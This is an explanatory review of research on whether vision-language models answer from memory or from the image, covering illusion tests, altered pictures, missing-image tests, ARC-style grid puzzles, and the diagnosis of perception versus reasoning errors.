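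## Illusions, altered pictures and missing images: answers that come from memory

A model trained on much of the web has processed many descriptions of famous pictures, four-legged dogs and ordinary chest X-rays, so it can give a human-looking answer to a question about an image without getting the answer from the image. Researchers test for this by changing the picture so that the remembered answer is wrong, or by removing the picture.

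### Illusions without the illusion

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer because of the direction of the arrowheads at its ends. A model that answers that one line looks longer although the two are equal may have processed the lines much as people do, or it may have recognized the figure and repeated the textbook explanation.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, separated these possibilities by giving each of ten illusions a neighbour that looks similar but contains no trick. In the neighbour of the Müller-Lyer figure, one line really is much longer. A simplified control picture checked that the model could answer the basic question at all. The expected answers are:

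| Observer | Equal lines with arrowheads | Very unequal lines with arrowheads | Unequal lines alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | One looks longer | One is longer | One is longer |
| A system that recalls the textbook | One looks longer, but they are equal | One looks longer, but they are equal | One is longer |
| A system that measures accurately | They are equal | One is longer | One is longer |

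The first picture cannot tell a person from a system that recalls the textbook, but the second can.

Of the eight models that Ullman tested in December 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini gave the most human-like answers to the real illusions. They also described most of the similar pictures that contained no illusion as illusions, and all or nearly all of them when the prompt began "In the following visual illusion". They called some of the controls illusions too. The other five models did poorly on all three kinds of picture, so we can learn little about recall from their errors. Ten pictures are enough to show that the problem existed, but not how common it was. Ullman grants that people who know the illusions might also say "equal" at a glance, but they would correct themselves if they looked again.

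### Newer models and newly drawn illusions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with 27 illusions and 15 models. They altered each illusion to reverse the correct answer, then made matching versions of the original and altered pictures without the parts that cause the illusion. They asked the models two opposite questions ("the same?" and "different?") and counted a response as correct only if both answers were right.

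GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the altered ones. Without the parts that cause the illusion, it scored 96.55% and 52.24%, respectively. GPT-5 therefore often called things equal when they weren't, even in plain pictures, and it almost always did so when the familiar figure was present.

Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge raised its accuracy on altered size illusions by 63.97 points and lowered it on the original illusions by 84.30 points. Sun and colleagues take the gain as a sign that GPT-5 can see the differences once it stops relying on memory. But a model that merely switched its default answer from "the same" to "different" would produce the same two changes.

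They also diagnose different causes in different models, such as memory overriding vision in GPT-5 and weak vision in the Qwen models. They base this on how far accuracy fell with and without the illusion. That comparison is hard to interpret because GPT-5's accuracy on the pictures without the illusion dropped from about 70% to 25% as the alteration became stronger, even though a larger difference should be easier to see.

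The newest test found more human-like results. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew new versions of 25 illusions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each illusion also had a reversed version, such as a Müller-Lyer figure with the arrowheads swapped so that the other line looks longer. A model that always prefers the top line would pick the illusory side half the time across the two versions. With reasoning on, Sonnet picked it in 85% of the answers that named a side, even after the prompt had stated that the lines were equal. For 16 of the 25 illusions, its answers depended on what was in the picture.

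For four other figures, both models still answered from the figure's general shape. In the Kanizsa figure, people see an illusory triangle between three notched discs. Watanabe turned the notches outward, which removes the triangle, but the models still reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of cases. Haiku also answered from the general shape for the rotating snakes, a still pattern that seems to turn. But Sonnet, with reasoning on, named the direction each version should seem to turn, so this figure is among Sonnet's 16.

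Even the 16 successes do not show that Sonnet misjudges lengths or shades as people do. When asked which line is *actually* longer, or an equivalent question, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time, whereas people who had never heard of the illusion would usually give it. Sonnet may have learned which arrowheads make a line look longer to people, and it could apply that rule just by detecting the arrowheads. Watanabe acknowledges that the data cannot rule this out.

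The experiment also lacked the most informative of Ullman's pictures, those that combine a real difference with the parts that cause the illusion. Watanabe included real differences of 10% only in pictures without those parts, and Sonnet detected these differences almost perfectly. So when Sonnet correctly called two lines with arrowheads equal, it could have measured them or remembered that the lines in this figure are always equal.

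### An illusion that models could not name

*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure that few people have written about, to make recall less likely. The figure shows a short sloping line at the lower left and a column of 11 dots at the right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. Only six of 131 people chose that dot, and the average answer was between the fourth and fifth. Five VLMs also answered too low, and chose the top dot in 2 of 299 trials. None of the four models asked to name the figure could do so.

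On a scale from 0 for the top dot to 10 for the bottom one, people averaged 4.15 and the models between 4.91 and 7.78. But the correct dot is at the top, so every possible error is in the same direction. A model that guessed at random, or always picked the middle dot, would average 5, and three of the five models were within 0.2 of that. The result therefore does not show that the models share the human illusion. Watanabe and colleagues recommend that future experiments put the correct dot in the middle of the column.

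The researchers also examined the internals of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Probes on its vision encoder identified the correct dot to within about 0.6 of a dot on average, while the model's answers were off by more than four. In the middle layers of the language model, "1" was briefly the leading candidate answer before later layers replaced it with numbers around 5. The researchers conclude that the late layers override a correct visual judgement.

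If so, the cause differs from the human one, since earlier research found that people misperceive the slope itself. But "1" also rose in the same layers when the model had to complete the sentence "The topmost dot is the", which requires no judgement about the line. "1" may just be a common early candidate in sentences about dots.

### Animals with an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer from memory by showing them pictures of familiar things with one small change, such as a dog with five legs, an Adidas logo with four stripes or a chessboard with a piece missing. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, their average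 accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version instead.

| Pictures | Correct, five models | Expected but wrong, five models | Correct, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12% | 94.14% | 4.76% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 92.99% | 14.95% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 88.92% | 25.83% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% | 84.72% |
| Game boards (rows and columns) | 2.26% | 93.45% | 18.15% |
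| Optical illusions (yes or no) | 50.87% | 49.05% | 48.48% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% | 43.45% | 18.15% |
| Average | 17.05% | 75.70% | 30.72% |

The grids were new, so no model could have remembered them. Each contained one cell that broke the pattern, and the models often gave the number that would have fit the pattern instead. So a model's expectations can come from the rest of the picture as well as from memory.

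Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%. Vo and colleagues infer that the background helps a model recognize the subject and so prompts the usual answer. The share of usual answers fell by 40.58 points, almost twice the gain in accuracy, so when models dropped the usual answer, they gave another wrong one about half the time. The researchers also cropped the animal pictures, which may have made the legs easier to count for reasons unrelated to memory.

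Memory was clearly not the only problem. For the animal images, the researchers gave two models labelled examples and a hint that the number of legs was unusual. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy reached only 8.30%, so it still could not count the legs reliably.

A further experiment suggests that the encoder could get the leg count from the image. A probe on the encoder of LLaVA-OneVision, a small VLM, distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy, but the complete model answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged ones. However, an image generator had added the fifth legs in a separate editing step, so the probe may have learned to detect traces of editing. Plain rectangles drawn by a program avoid this problem, and a probe could still tell four from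 five almost perfectly. The complete model was only 65.52% accurate on these, although prior knowledge gave no reason to favor either number.

### People make a weaker version of the error

Vo and colleagues showed the same animals to 78 people for 0.2 to 2 seconds. Each person saw five altered and five normal pictures.

| Viewing time | Correct on altered animals | Usual number given for altered animals |
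|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.00% | 34.44% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.00% | 17.50% |
| 1 second | 82.86% | 14.29% |
| 2 seconds | 93.75% | 5.00% |
| Five VLMs | 2.12% | 94.14% |

People who had only a glimpse gave the usual number about a third of the time, and this accounted for over two thirds of their errors. Prior knowledge therefore distorts human counting in the same direction. With two seconds to look, the error almost disappeared. The comparison somewhat favours people, because half of their pictures were altered and they could learn to expect extra legs. But even with the normal and altered animals side by side, the five VLMs detected the difference in the number of legs in only 11.76% of cases, when guessing would give 50%.

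Longer reasoning had a less consistent effect on models than longer viewing had on people. As the number of reasoning tokens grew, accuracy rose to about 40% and then declined, while the share of expected answers kept falling. The models set the length of their own reasoning, so the longest reasoning may have gone to the hardest pictures.

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, avoided this difficulty by interrupting a model's reasoning at various points and making it answer immediately, so that they could compare shorter and longer reasoning about the same question. Reasoning helped at first, but on two tests that depend heavily on vision, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak. This decline is much smaller than the one Vo and colleagues observed, which suggests that differences between pictures explain part of the larger decline.

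### Questions about pictures that do not exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a more drastic test. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories and sent them to models with no image attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. A routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

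The descriptions were specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Such answers are often correct on standard tests. Across six tests, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when the researchers withheld the images and videos. The tests cover radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA), medicine (MedXpertQA-MM), university subjects (MMMU-Pro) and video (Video-MME and Video-MMMU).

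Part of what the models kept is luck, because these tests consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. For three of them, Asadi and colleagues report enough detail to subtract what guessing would earn. The results for GPT-5.1 are:

| Test | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
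| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |

On MicroVQA, for example, guessing among five options gives 20%. The model scored 41.5 points above this with images and 23.8 points above it without them, so it kept 57% of its advantage over guessing. The figures adjusted for guessing are lower, but still very high for tests meant to measure vision.

Models can guess many of the answers from the text of the questions alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray test, with the images removed. On new questions from the same test, it beat every leading VLM and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had no such chance to learn the test's patterns, so the result is better evidence of a flaw in the test than of how VLMs normally answer.

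In another control, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell in most categories. They infer that a model that proceeds as if it had an image uses patterns that it does not use when openly guessing. However, the prompts also differed in that only the guessing prompt asked for a reason, and the researchers say that the internal mechanism still needs testing.

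### What a written description of looking is worth

Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one. This is their own judgement, since they report no blind test in which other people tried to tell the two apart. Even so, a fluent description of an image is not evidence that a model used the image, because the same models also write fluent descriptions without one.

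This matters for the written reasoning in earlier experiments. GPT-5.4 described following a spiral from dot to dot, and its high accuracy on loose spirals supports that description. The description alone would have been much weaker evidence that it did so. The same caution applies to the rules that models state for their puzzle solutions and to the descriptions that researchers use to diagnose errors.

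*Visual Reasoning Tracer* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) checked models' written reasoning by requiring them to mark in the picture every object that the reasoning relied on, as well as the final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly marked only 26.6% of the intermediate objects that human annotators considered necessary, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on marked examples reached 66.3%. A low score may also mean that a model reasoned differently from the annotators or cannot draw accurate outlines. And a model could mark the right objects without having used them to reach its answer.

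### Answering from one picture out of several

Removing every image does not show whether a model uses all the images it has. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 32,688 multi-image questions from 19 tests and found that one image, or the question alone, was enough to answer 24.2% of them. They removed these and other faulty questions and built a new test from those that require more than one image.

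They then compared three conditions in 23 open models, replacing hidden pictures with plain grey ones. The share of the benefit of all the pictures that a single picture provides is

ρ = (accuracy with one picture − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all pictures − accuracy with none).

The median ρ was 0.78 for the questions the researchers had removed and 0.18 for those they kept. For a model that scores 30% with no pictures and 70% with all of them, these values correspond to scores of about 61% and 37%, respectively, with one picture. Some gap was inevitable, since the researchers had sorted the questions by whether one picture was enough.

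On questions that require several pictures, 75% to 85% of the wrong answers from three models matched an answer the same model gave when it could see only one of the pictures. Picking a wrong option at random would produce a match in 46% to 53% of cases. The pattern persisted when Cho and colleagues excluded wrong answers that the model also gave with no pictures, so memory and wording do not fully explain it. The models were using visual evidence, but often too little of it. Claude Opus 5.5, the best commercial model on the hardest 400 questions, scored 67.9% on them.

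Models may also rely on expectations when they compare pictures. In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) asked older models which objects two scenes had in common. The models recognized objects well in single pictures, but when comparing scenes they often named objects that were not in both. They made this mistake more often when the scenes contained similar objects, which would make sense if they relied on which objects usually appear together.

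### When the picture does change the answer

These results don't show that models ignore images in general. For the questions that Cho and colleagues kept, hiding all but one picture removed most of the benefit of seeing the pictures, so the hidden ones must have influenced the answers.

Asadi and colleagues' data contain similar evidence. They removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of each test. A model that ignored the images would do no better than guessing on the rest, and probably worse, because it would tend to repeat its earlier wrong answers. GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, where guessing gives 25%, so it must have used the images for most of these. On the remaining MicroVQA questions it scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing, so there is no sign that the microscope images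 helped. The same model can therefore depend on the images in one test and on the text in another.

Making a model locate objects before it answers can also reduce its reliance on memory. Moondream-2B, a small VLM, counts by marking the position of each object. It answered correctly for 74.36% of Vo and colleagues' altered animals, compared with 2.12% for the five much larger models. It scored only 1.79% on counting the rows and columns of game boards, so pointing seems to help mainly with separate objects. Merely prompting the five larger models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

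Showing the picture again has a smaller effect. Tian and colleagues inserted the image at four points in a model's reasoning, and each time the model's attention to it rose sharply. Final accuracy was about 1.5 points higher than with ordinary reasoning.

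## Grid puzzles: correct answers reached by unintended rules

Vo and colleagues' five-legged animals exposed models that relied on memory, because the remembered answer was wrong. But a solver can also reach the right answer by an unintended method. Researchers study this with grid puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. If the solver also states its rule, researchers can check whether it is the one the designers intended.

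### A ConceptARC puzzle

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the best-known puzzles of this kind in 2019, in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and a new grid that the solver has to change in the same way. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only knowledge that people have from birth or early childhood, such as knowing that scenes contain objects and that one object can be inside another.

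Solving one ARC puzzle is weak evidence that a solver grasps the concept behind it, because some other strategy may work on that puzzle. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) therefore provides ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle has three new grids to solve, for a total of 480. The puzzles are meant to be easy, and people given three attempts per grid had an average accuracy of 83% to 97%, depending on the concept.

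In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. The table shows an invented version in which every grid contains four shapes of the same size. The numbers are the codes researchers use for colours when they give a model the grid as text.

| Grid | Shapes before, from top to bottom | Shapes after |
|---|---|---|
| First example | Blue (1), green (3), yellow (4), red (2) | Green, yellow |
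| Second example | Red (2), cyan (8), orange (7), green (3) | Cyan, orange |
| New grid | Yellow (4), blue (1), cyan (8), red (2) | ? |

A person would probably keep the blue and cyan shapes. But removing the two shapes with the lowest codes also fits both examples. On the new grid, that rule removes blue and red and keeps yellow and cyan.

Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a rule of this kind for the real puzzle. It sorted the shapes by size, "then by their color value in ascending order as a tie-breaker", and removed the first two. The resulting grid was wrong. No person looking at the picture would use this rule, because the picture contains no color codes. Red comes after blue and before green only in the text version, where the numbering is arbitrary.

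### What the models and people scored

Gemini's rule comes from *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the 480 grids. The models received the grids as rows of numbers or as images, with or without the ability to run Python code, and had to give both the new grid and a rule in words. The human data came from Moskvichev and colleagues' study, in which people saw the puzzles as pictures and drew their answers in an editor.

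The table gives the share of grids that each solver got right on the first attempt, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

| Solver | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

The researchers then graded each rule by hand as intended if it captured the designers' concept, unintended but valid if it fit the examples without capturing that concept, or wrong if it did not fit the examples. For the puzzle about top and bottom objects, Claude stated the intended rule and Gemini stated an unintended but valid one. o3's rule was wrong because it removed every shape of the smallest size.

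The next table covers only correct grids. It omits Claude and Gemini on images, because they solved only about 30 grids each.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended but valid | Wrong | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text with Python | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini, text with Python | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude, text with Python | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| o3, images with Python | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
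| People, images | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct grids o3 produced from text input therefore came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's correct grids. In one puzzle, the intended answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead found the rarest colours, sorted their codes and chose the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

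Unintended rules were most common in puzzles about stacked shapes, where they made up 71% of the models' valid rules when the puzzles were given as text. In one such puzzle, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule probably worked because the shapes above hid parts of the bottom one. It would fail on a stack whose bottom shape was mostly visible.

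### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test's designers want to measure. A student can perform above their competence on a mathematics exam by memorizing the answers, or below it by misreading the questions.

Beger and colleagues argue that accuracy overstates the models' competence on text and understates it on images. Their data on the models with access to Python can be used to compare accuracy with how often each model stated the intended rule across all 480 grids, including those it got wrong.

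| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With text input, o3's accuracy was 18 points higher than the rate at which it stated the intended rule, and Gemini's was 14 points higher. Claude was an exception, stating the intended rule about as often as o3 but solving 99 fewer grids. About half of o3's lead came from unintended rules that gave correct grids, and the other half came from grids where both the rule and the answer were right. Claude often stated the intended rule but then produced a wrong grid, or a correct one in the wrong format.

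On images, all three models produced the intended rule more often than the correct grid. The gap was larger for o3 without Python, which produced the intended rule for about 30% of the grids and solved 5.6%. Python raised o3's accuracy by 24 points but its rate of intended rules by only 10, so Python seems to have helped more with reading the image and constructing the answer than with finding the rule.

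The answer format probably widened the gap between models and people on images. One wrong cell makes a whole grid wrong, and the models often misjudged the grid's size. People drew their answers in an editor with a copy button, which should have helped when most of the grid stayed the same. In the "clean up" puzzles, where the solver removes stray cells and reproduces everything else, people scored 89% and o3, given images and access to Python, scored 23.3%. In the counting puzzles, where the answers are often small, people scored 61% and o3 scored 53.3%.

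### Whether a stated rule is the rule used

A model may state one rule and use another, so Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule would produce the grid the model gave with it. The rule and grid matched in 92% to 98% of the cases they examined, depending on the model and the type of input.

A match between o3's rule and its grid is weaker evidence that o3 used the rule when the grid is correct, because several rules can produce the same correct answer. When o3 received the puzzles as text and could use Python, 52% of its wrong grids came with an unintended but valid rule. Since o3's rules and grids disagreed in only about 2% of cases, most of these wrong grids must be the ones that the unintended rules produce. That would be unlikely if the rules had nothing to do with how o3 solved the puzzles. However, o3 may have worked out each grid first in its reasoning tokens and then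 written a rule to fit it.

The rules also changed between attempts. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 grids, its rules fell into the same category all three times on only 54% to 56% of the grids. Grading explains only some of this variation, because two graders judging the same rule agreed 85% of the time, while two runs of the same model received the same grade 66% to 71% of the time. A stated rule is therefore evidence about one attempt, and a model may have no fixed strategy for a given puzzle.

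Researchers can test whether a model relies on the digits that encode colours, without relying on the rules it states, by changing those digits, which the intended rule ignores. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&" and gave them to GPT-5.2. Its accuracy over two runs was 77.2% and 80.8% with digits, and 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. Beger and colleagues suggest that the model has become too specialized in the numerical format and may be using numerical shortcuts. But strings of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to process, whatever rule it uses. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a better test, because the format would stay the same.

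### Limits of the comparison with people

The difference between o3's 27% and people's 7% is uncertain because about 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids were missing or unclear. This was so even though Moskvichev and colleagues asked people for a rule only after they had solved a grid, and excluded 55 of 482 participants for empty or nonsensical explanations. If all of the missing or unclear rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the real gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

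There are no rules from people for the grids they failed to solve, so nobody knows how often people find the intended concept but draw the wrong answer. For the models, cases of this kind are the main evidence that accuracy on images understates competence.

People also never saw the puzzles as numbers. They might use the codes too if they had to work from rows of digits, which Beger and colleagues acknowledge is untested. Comparing people with o3 on images only partly avoids this problem, because o3 could use Python to turn the images into numbers. When stating their rules, people more often wrote about objects and shapes, and the models about cells, rows and values. But the researchers compared the wording only for models that had received text, so the models may simply have been describing their input.

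The "intended" rule is the one the puzzle's human designers had in mind. Gemini's rule for the top and bottom objects also fits every example, so it is not logically worse. For 476 of the 480 grids, at least one participant stated the intended rule, so people do use the designers' concepts. Matching those concepts is evidence that a model is human-like, but it does not show that human-likeness is a fair standard for a machine.

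### Using the same rule in several ways

Someone who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than solve one grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, could do this on 400 of the original ARC puzzles. For each puzzle, a model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work out a possible "before" grid from an "after" grid.

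The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five additional tasks on only 21% to 58%. Some drop was inevitable, since even a solver with a 90% chance of passing each task independently would pass all five only 59% of the time. The study has no human scores on the five tasks, so it cannot show how far the models fall short of people.

The researchers also report that models' answers often conflict with rules the same models have stated correctly. When the program was correct but the answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. This figure is low largely because of how the researchers selected the cases, since a fully correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer. It still shows that most of these errors did not come from consistently applying a wrong rule. But the models did each task in a new context, so they had to infer the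 rule from the examples again. Stated rules varied a lot between runs in the earlier study, so a model may have inferred a different rule the second time instead of misapplying the first.

### Puzzles grouped by operation or by concept

Researchers can also look for the concepts in a model's internal activations. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles and used it to build ConceptARC-100, which has 100 puzzles for each of the 16 concepts. They gave open models the puzzles as text, with three examples and ten new grids per puzzle.

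The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. A model that either applied the full rule perfectly or had no rule at all would solve all ten grids or none, so Qwen must often have had a partial rule or misapplied a good one. Faulty puzzles are unlikely to explain most of the failures, because on 69% of the puzzles, each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model.

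Mondorf and colleagues recorded the model's activations just after it had processed the three examples, and measured which kinds of puzzles had similar activations. Two puzzles can share a concept or an operation. For example, one puzzle might require recolouring the objects inside a box. A puzzle that requires removing the objects inside a box shares its concept, "inside and outside", while one that requires recolouring the objects above a line shares its operation.

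At layer 39, where grouping by operation was strongest, puzzles with the same operation were closer together than puzzles with different operations in 73.4% of comparisons (chance is 50%). The figure for puzzles with the same concept was 64.5%. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure for operations was still 71.6%, so visual similarity does not explain most of the effect.

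Grouping by which objects the rule selects, such as those inside a box, was weaker still, at 57.7%. This fits the earlier study's results on the puzzle about the top and bottom objects, where all three models' output rules involved removing something but differed on what to remove. That puzzle is only one example, though, and the two studies used different models.

The results do not show that the model uses these groupings to solve puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues describe the link as correlational and suggest changing the activations to see whether the answers change. Operations may also form tighter groups because they are narrower categories than concepts. People who could sort the puzzles freely might well group them by operation too, putting all the recolouring puzzles together. An independent annotator identified the intended concept for 96.75% of the puzzles, but only had to choose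 from a list of the 16 concepts.

### Higher scores, same question

Scores on ARC puzzles have risen steeply since the 2025 experiments. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, according to figures from ARC Prize, which runs the tests (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). In ARC Prize's 2026 competition, the best entry scored 91.25% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The image scores of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 are now out of date. GPT-6 Astra has since matched people on other tests of two-dimensional spatial reasoning.

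ARC accuracy still measures only whether the grids are correct, so even a score of 95.8% doesn't show which rules produced them. Some newer systems make their rules easier to inspect. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Its agents write and test programs that transform the grids, and another component then reviews and revises the answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules in its own shorthand.

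A game note in shorthand, like a rule in words, could differ from the procedure the model follows. But when a program produces the final grid, the program is the procedure, so researchers can read it to see whether it selects the top object or the lowest colour code. They can also run it on a grid where the two rules give different answers, like the last one in the invented puzzle.

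## Dividing errors into failures of seeing and failures of reasoning

When a model solves a grid puzzle by writing a program, researchers can read the program to find out what went wrong. Most VLMs produce only an answer and perhaps some text, so researchers must infer the cause of an error. They usually attribute it to perception, knowledge or reasoning, a division that comes from human psychology. The division is useful because a model that misreads images needs a different fix from one that draws bad conclusions. But it assumes that a model sees and reasons in separate stages, and that one can fail while the other works.

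### One puzzle, three diagnoses

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) describes a puzzle that shows a frog egg, a tadpole and a tadpole with legs. The solver has to choose what comes next from a frog egg, an adult frog, a fish and a lizard. The answer is the adult frog, but suppose a model picks the lizard.

| Diagnosis | What may have happened | What should repair it |
|---|---|---|
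| Perception | The model took the tadpole with legs for a lizard | A correct description of the pictures |
| Knowledge | It recognized the tadpole but didn't know that tadpoles become frogs | The missing fact |
| Reasoning | It knew the life cycle but chose the animal most like the last picture | A better reasoner |

The wrong answer is the same in all three cases, so researchers can identify the cause only with other evidence, such as how the model describes the pictures or whether a particular kind of help corrects the answer.

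### Correct descriptions followed by wrong answers

VRIQ contains 1,391 puzzles, some with abstract shapes and others with real objects. On a sample of 300, people solved 90.3% of the abstract puzzles and 97.7% of the real-object ones. The best model scores were 70.9% on abstract puzzles (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 78.2% on real-object puzzles (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Comparisons between models are rough because Sol could write up to 16,384 tokens, while the other commercial models were generally limited to 1,024, which may have cut their reasoning short.

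For a subset called DiagVRIQ, the researchers chose 209 puzzles with real objects that they could describe without revealing the rule. Each model had to describe the puzzle, reason about it and answer in one response. GPT-5.2 then judged the description against a reference description that people had checked. The last column of the table was calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct descriptions | Correct answers after a correct description | Correct answers after a wrong description |
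|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 26.8% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 43 of 184 (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7% | 62.2% | 69.2% | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.3% | 90.7% | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 85.6% | 91.1% | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.0% | 84.7% | 88.1% | 28 of 32 (88%) |

The three strongest models missed 9% to 12% of the puzzles they had described correctly. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues conclude that describing a picture accurately is not enough to solve the puzzle reliably.

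The last column makes it hard to call those errors failures of reasoning. A wrong description usually meant a wrong answer for the three older models, but it made almost no difference to how often Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly. Of Claude's 19 wrong answers, 16 followed a correct description, so under the usual diagnosis 84% of its errors would count as reasoning failures. But about 86% of all its descriptions were correct, so we would expect a similar percentage even if its descriptions and answers were unrelated.

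One explanation the researchers raise is that these models can work out the answer before they write the description. A description may also omit a detail that the model used. The judge made some mistakes too, disagreeing with human annotators on about 13 of Claude's 209 descriptions. But even if 13 of the 30 descriptions judged wrong were correct and led to correct answers, Claude would still have solved 14 of the other 17 puzzles.

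DiagVRIQ also leaves out rotation and 3D puzzles, because the researchers could not describe them in words without losing information or revealing the transformation. It therefore tests the division on puzzles where seeing and reasoning are easiest to separate.

### What a correct description repairs

A more direct test is to give the model a correct description of the picture. The argument is that any errors that disappear were failures of perception, and any that remain are failures of reasoning. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added the reference descriptions to the pictures, Qwen's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 66.7% on sequence puzzles, but only from 52.9% to 56.9% on odd-one-out puzzles. GPT-4o gained 2.0 to 5.9 points, depending on the type of puzzle. The researchers did not try this with Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

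Replacing an image with a description also changes the format of the information. *TokenSwap* (2026) did the reverse, replacing parts of a text with matching images, and every model's accuracy fell. Adding blank images to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point, so longer input does not explain the drop. A model may therefore do better with a description because it handles text better, even if it had extracted everything from the picture.

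The effect also depends on the task. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) replaced images with captions written by another model. This lowered the score by less than 6.35% on three standard tests, but by 48.12% on a new test that included finding objects and spotting differences. If a caption leaves out the relevant detail, a model can't answer the question from it, however well it reasons.

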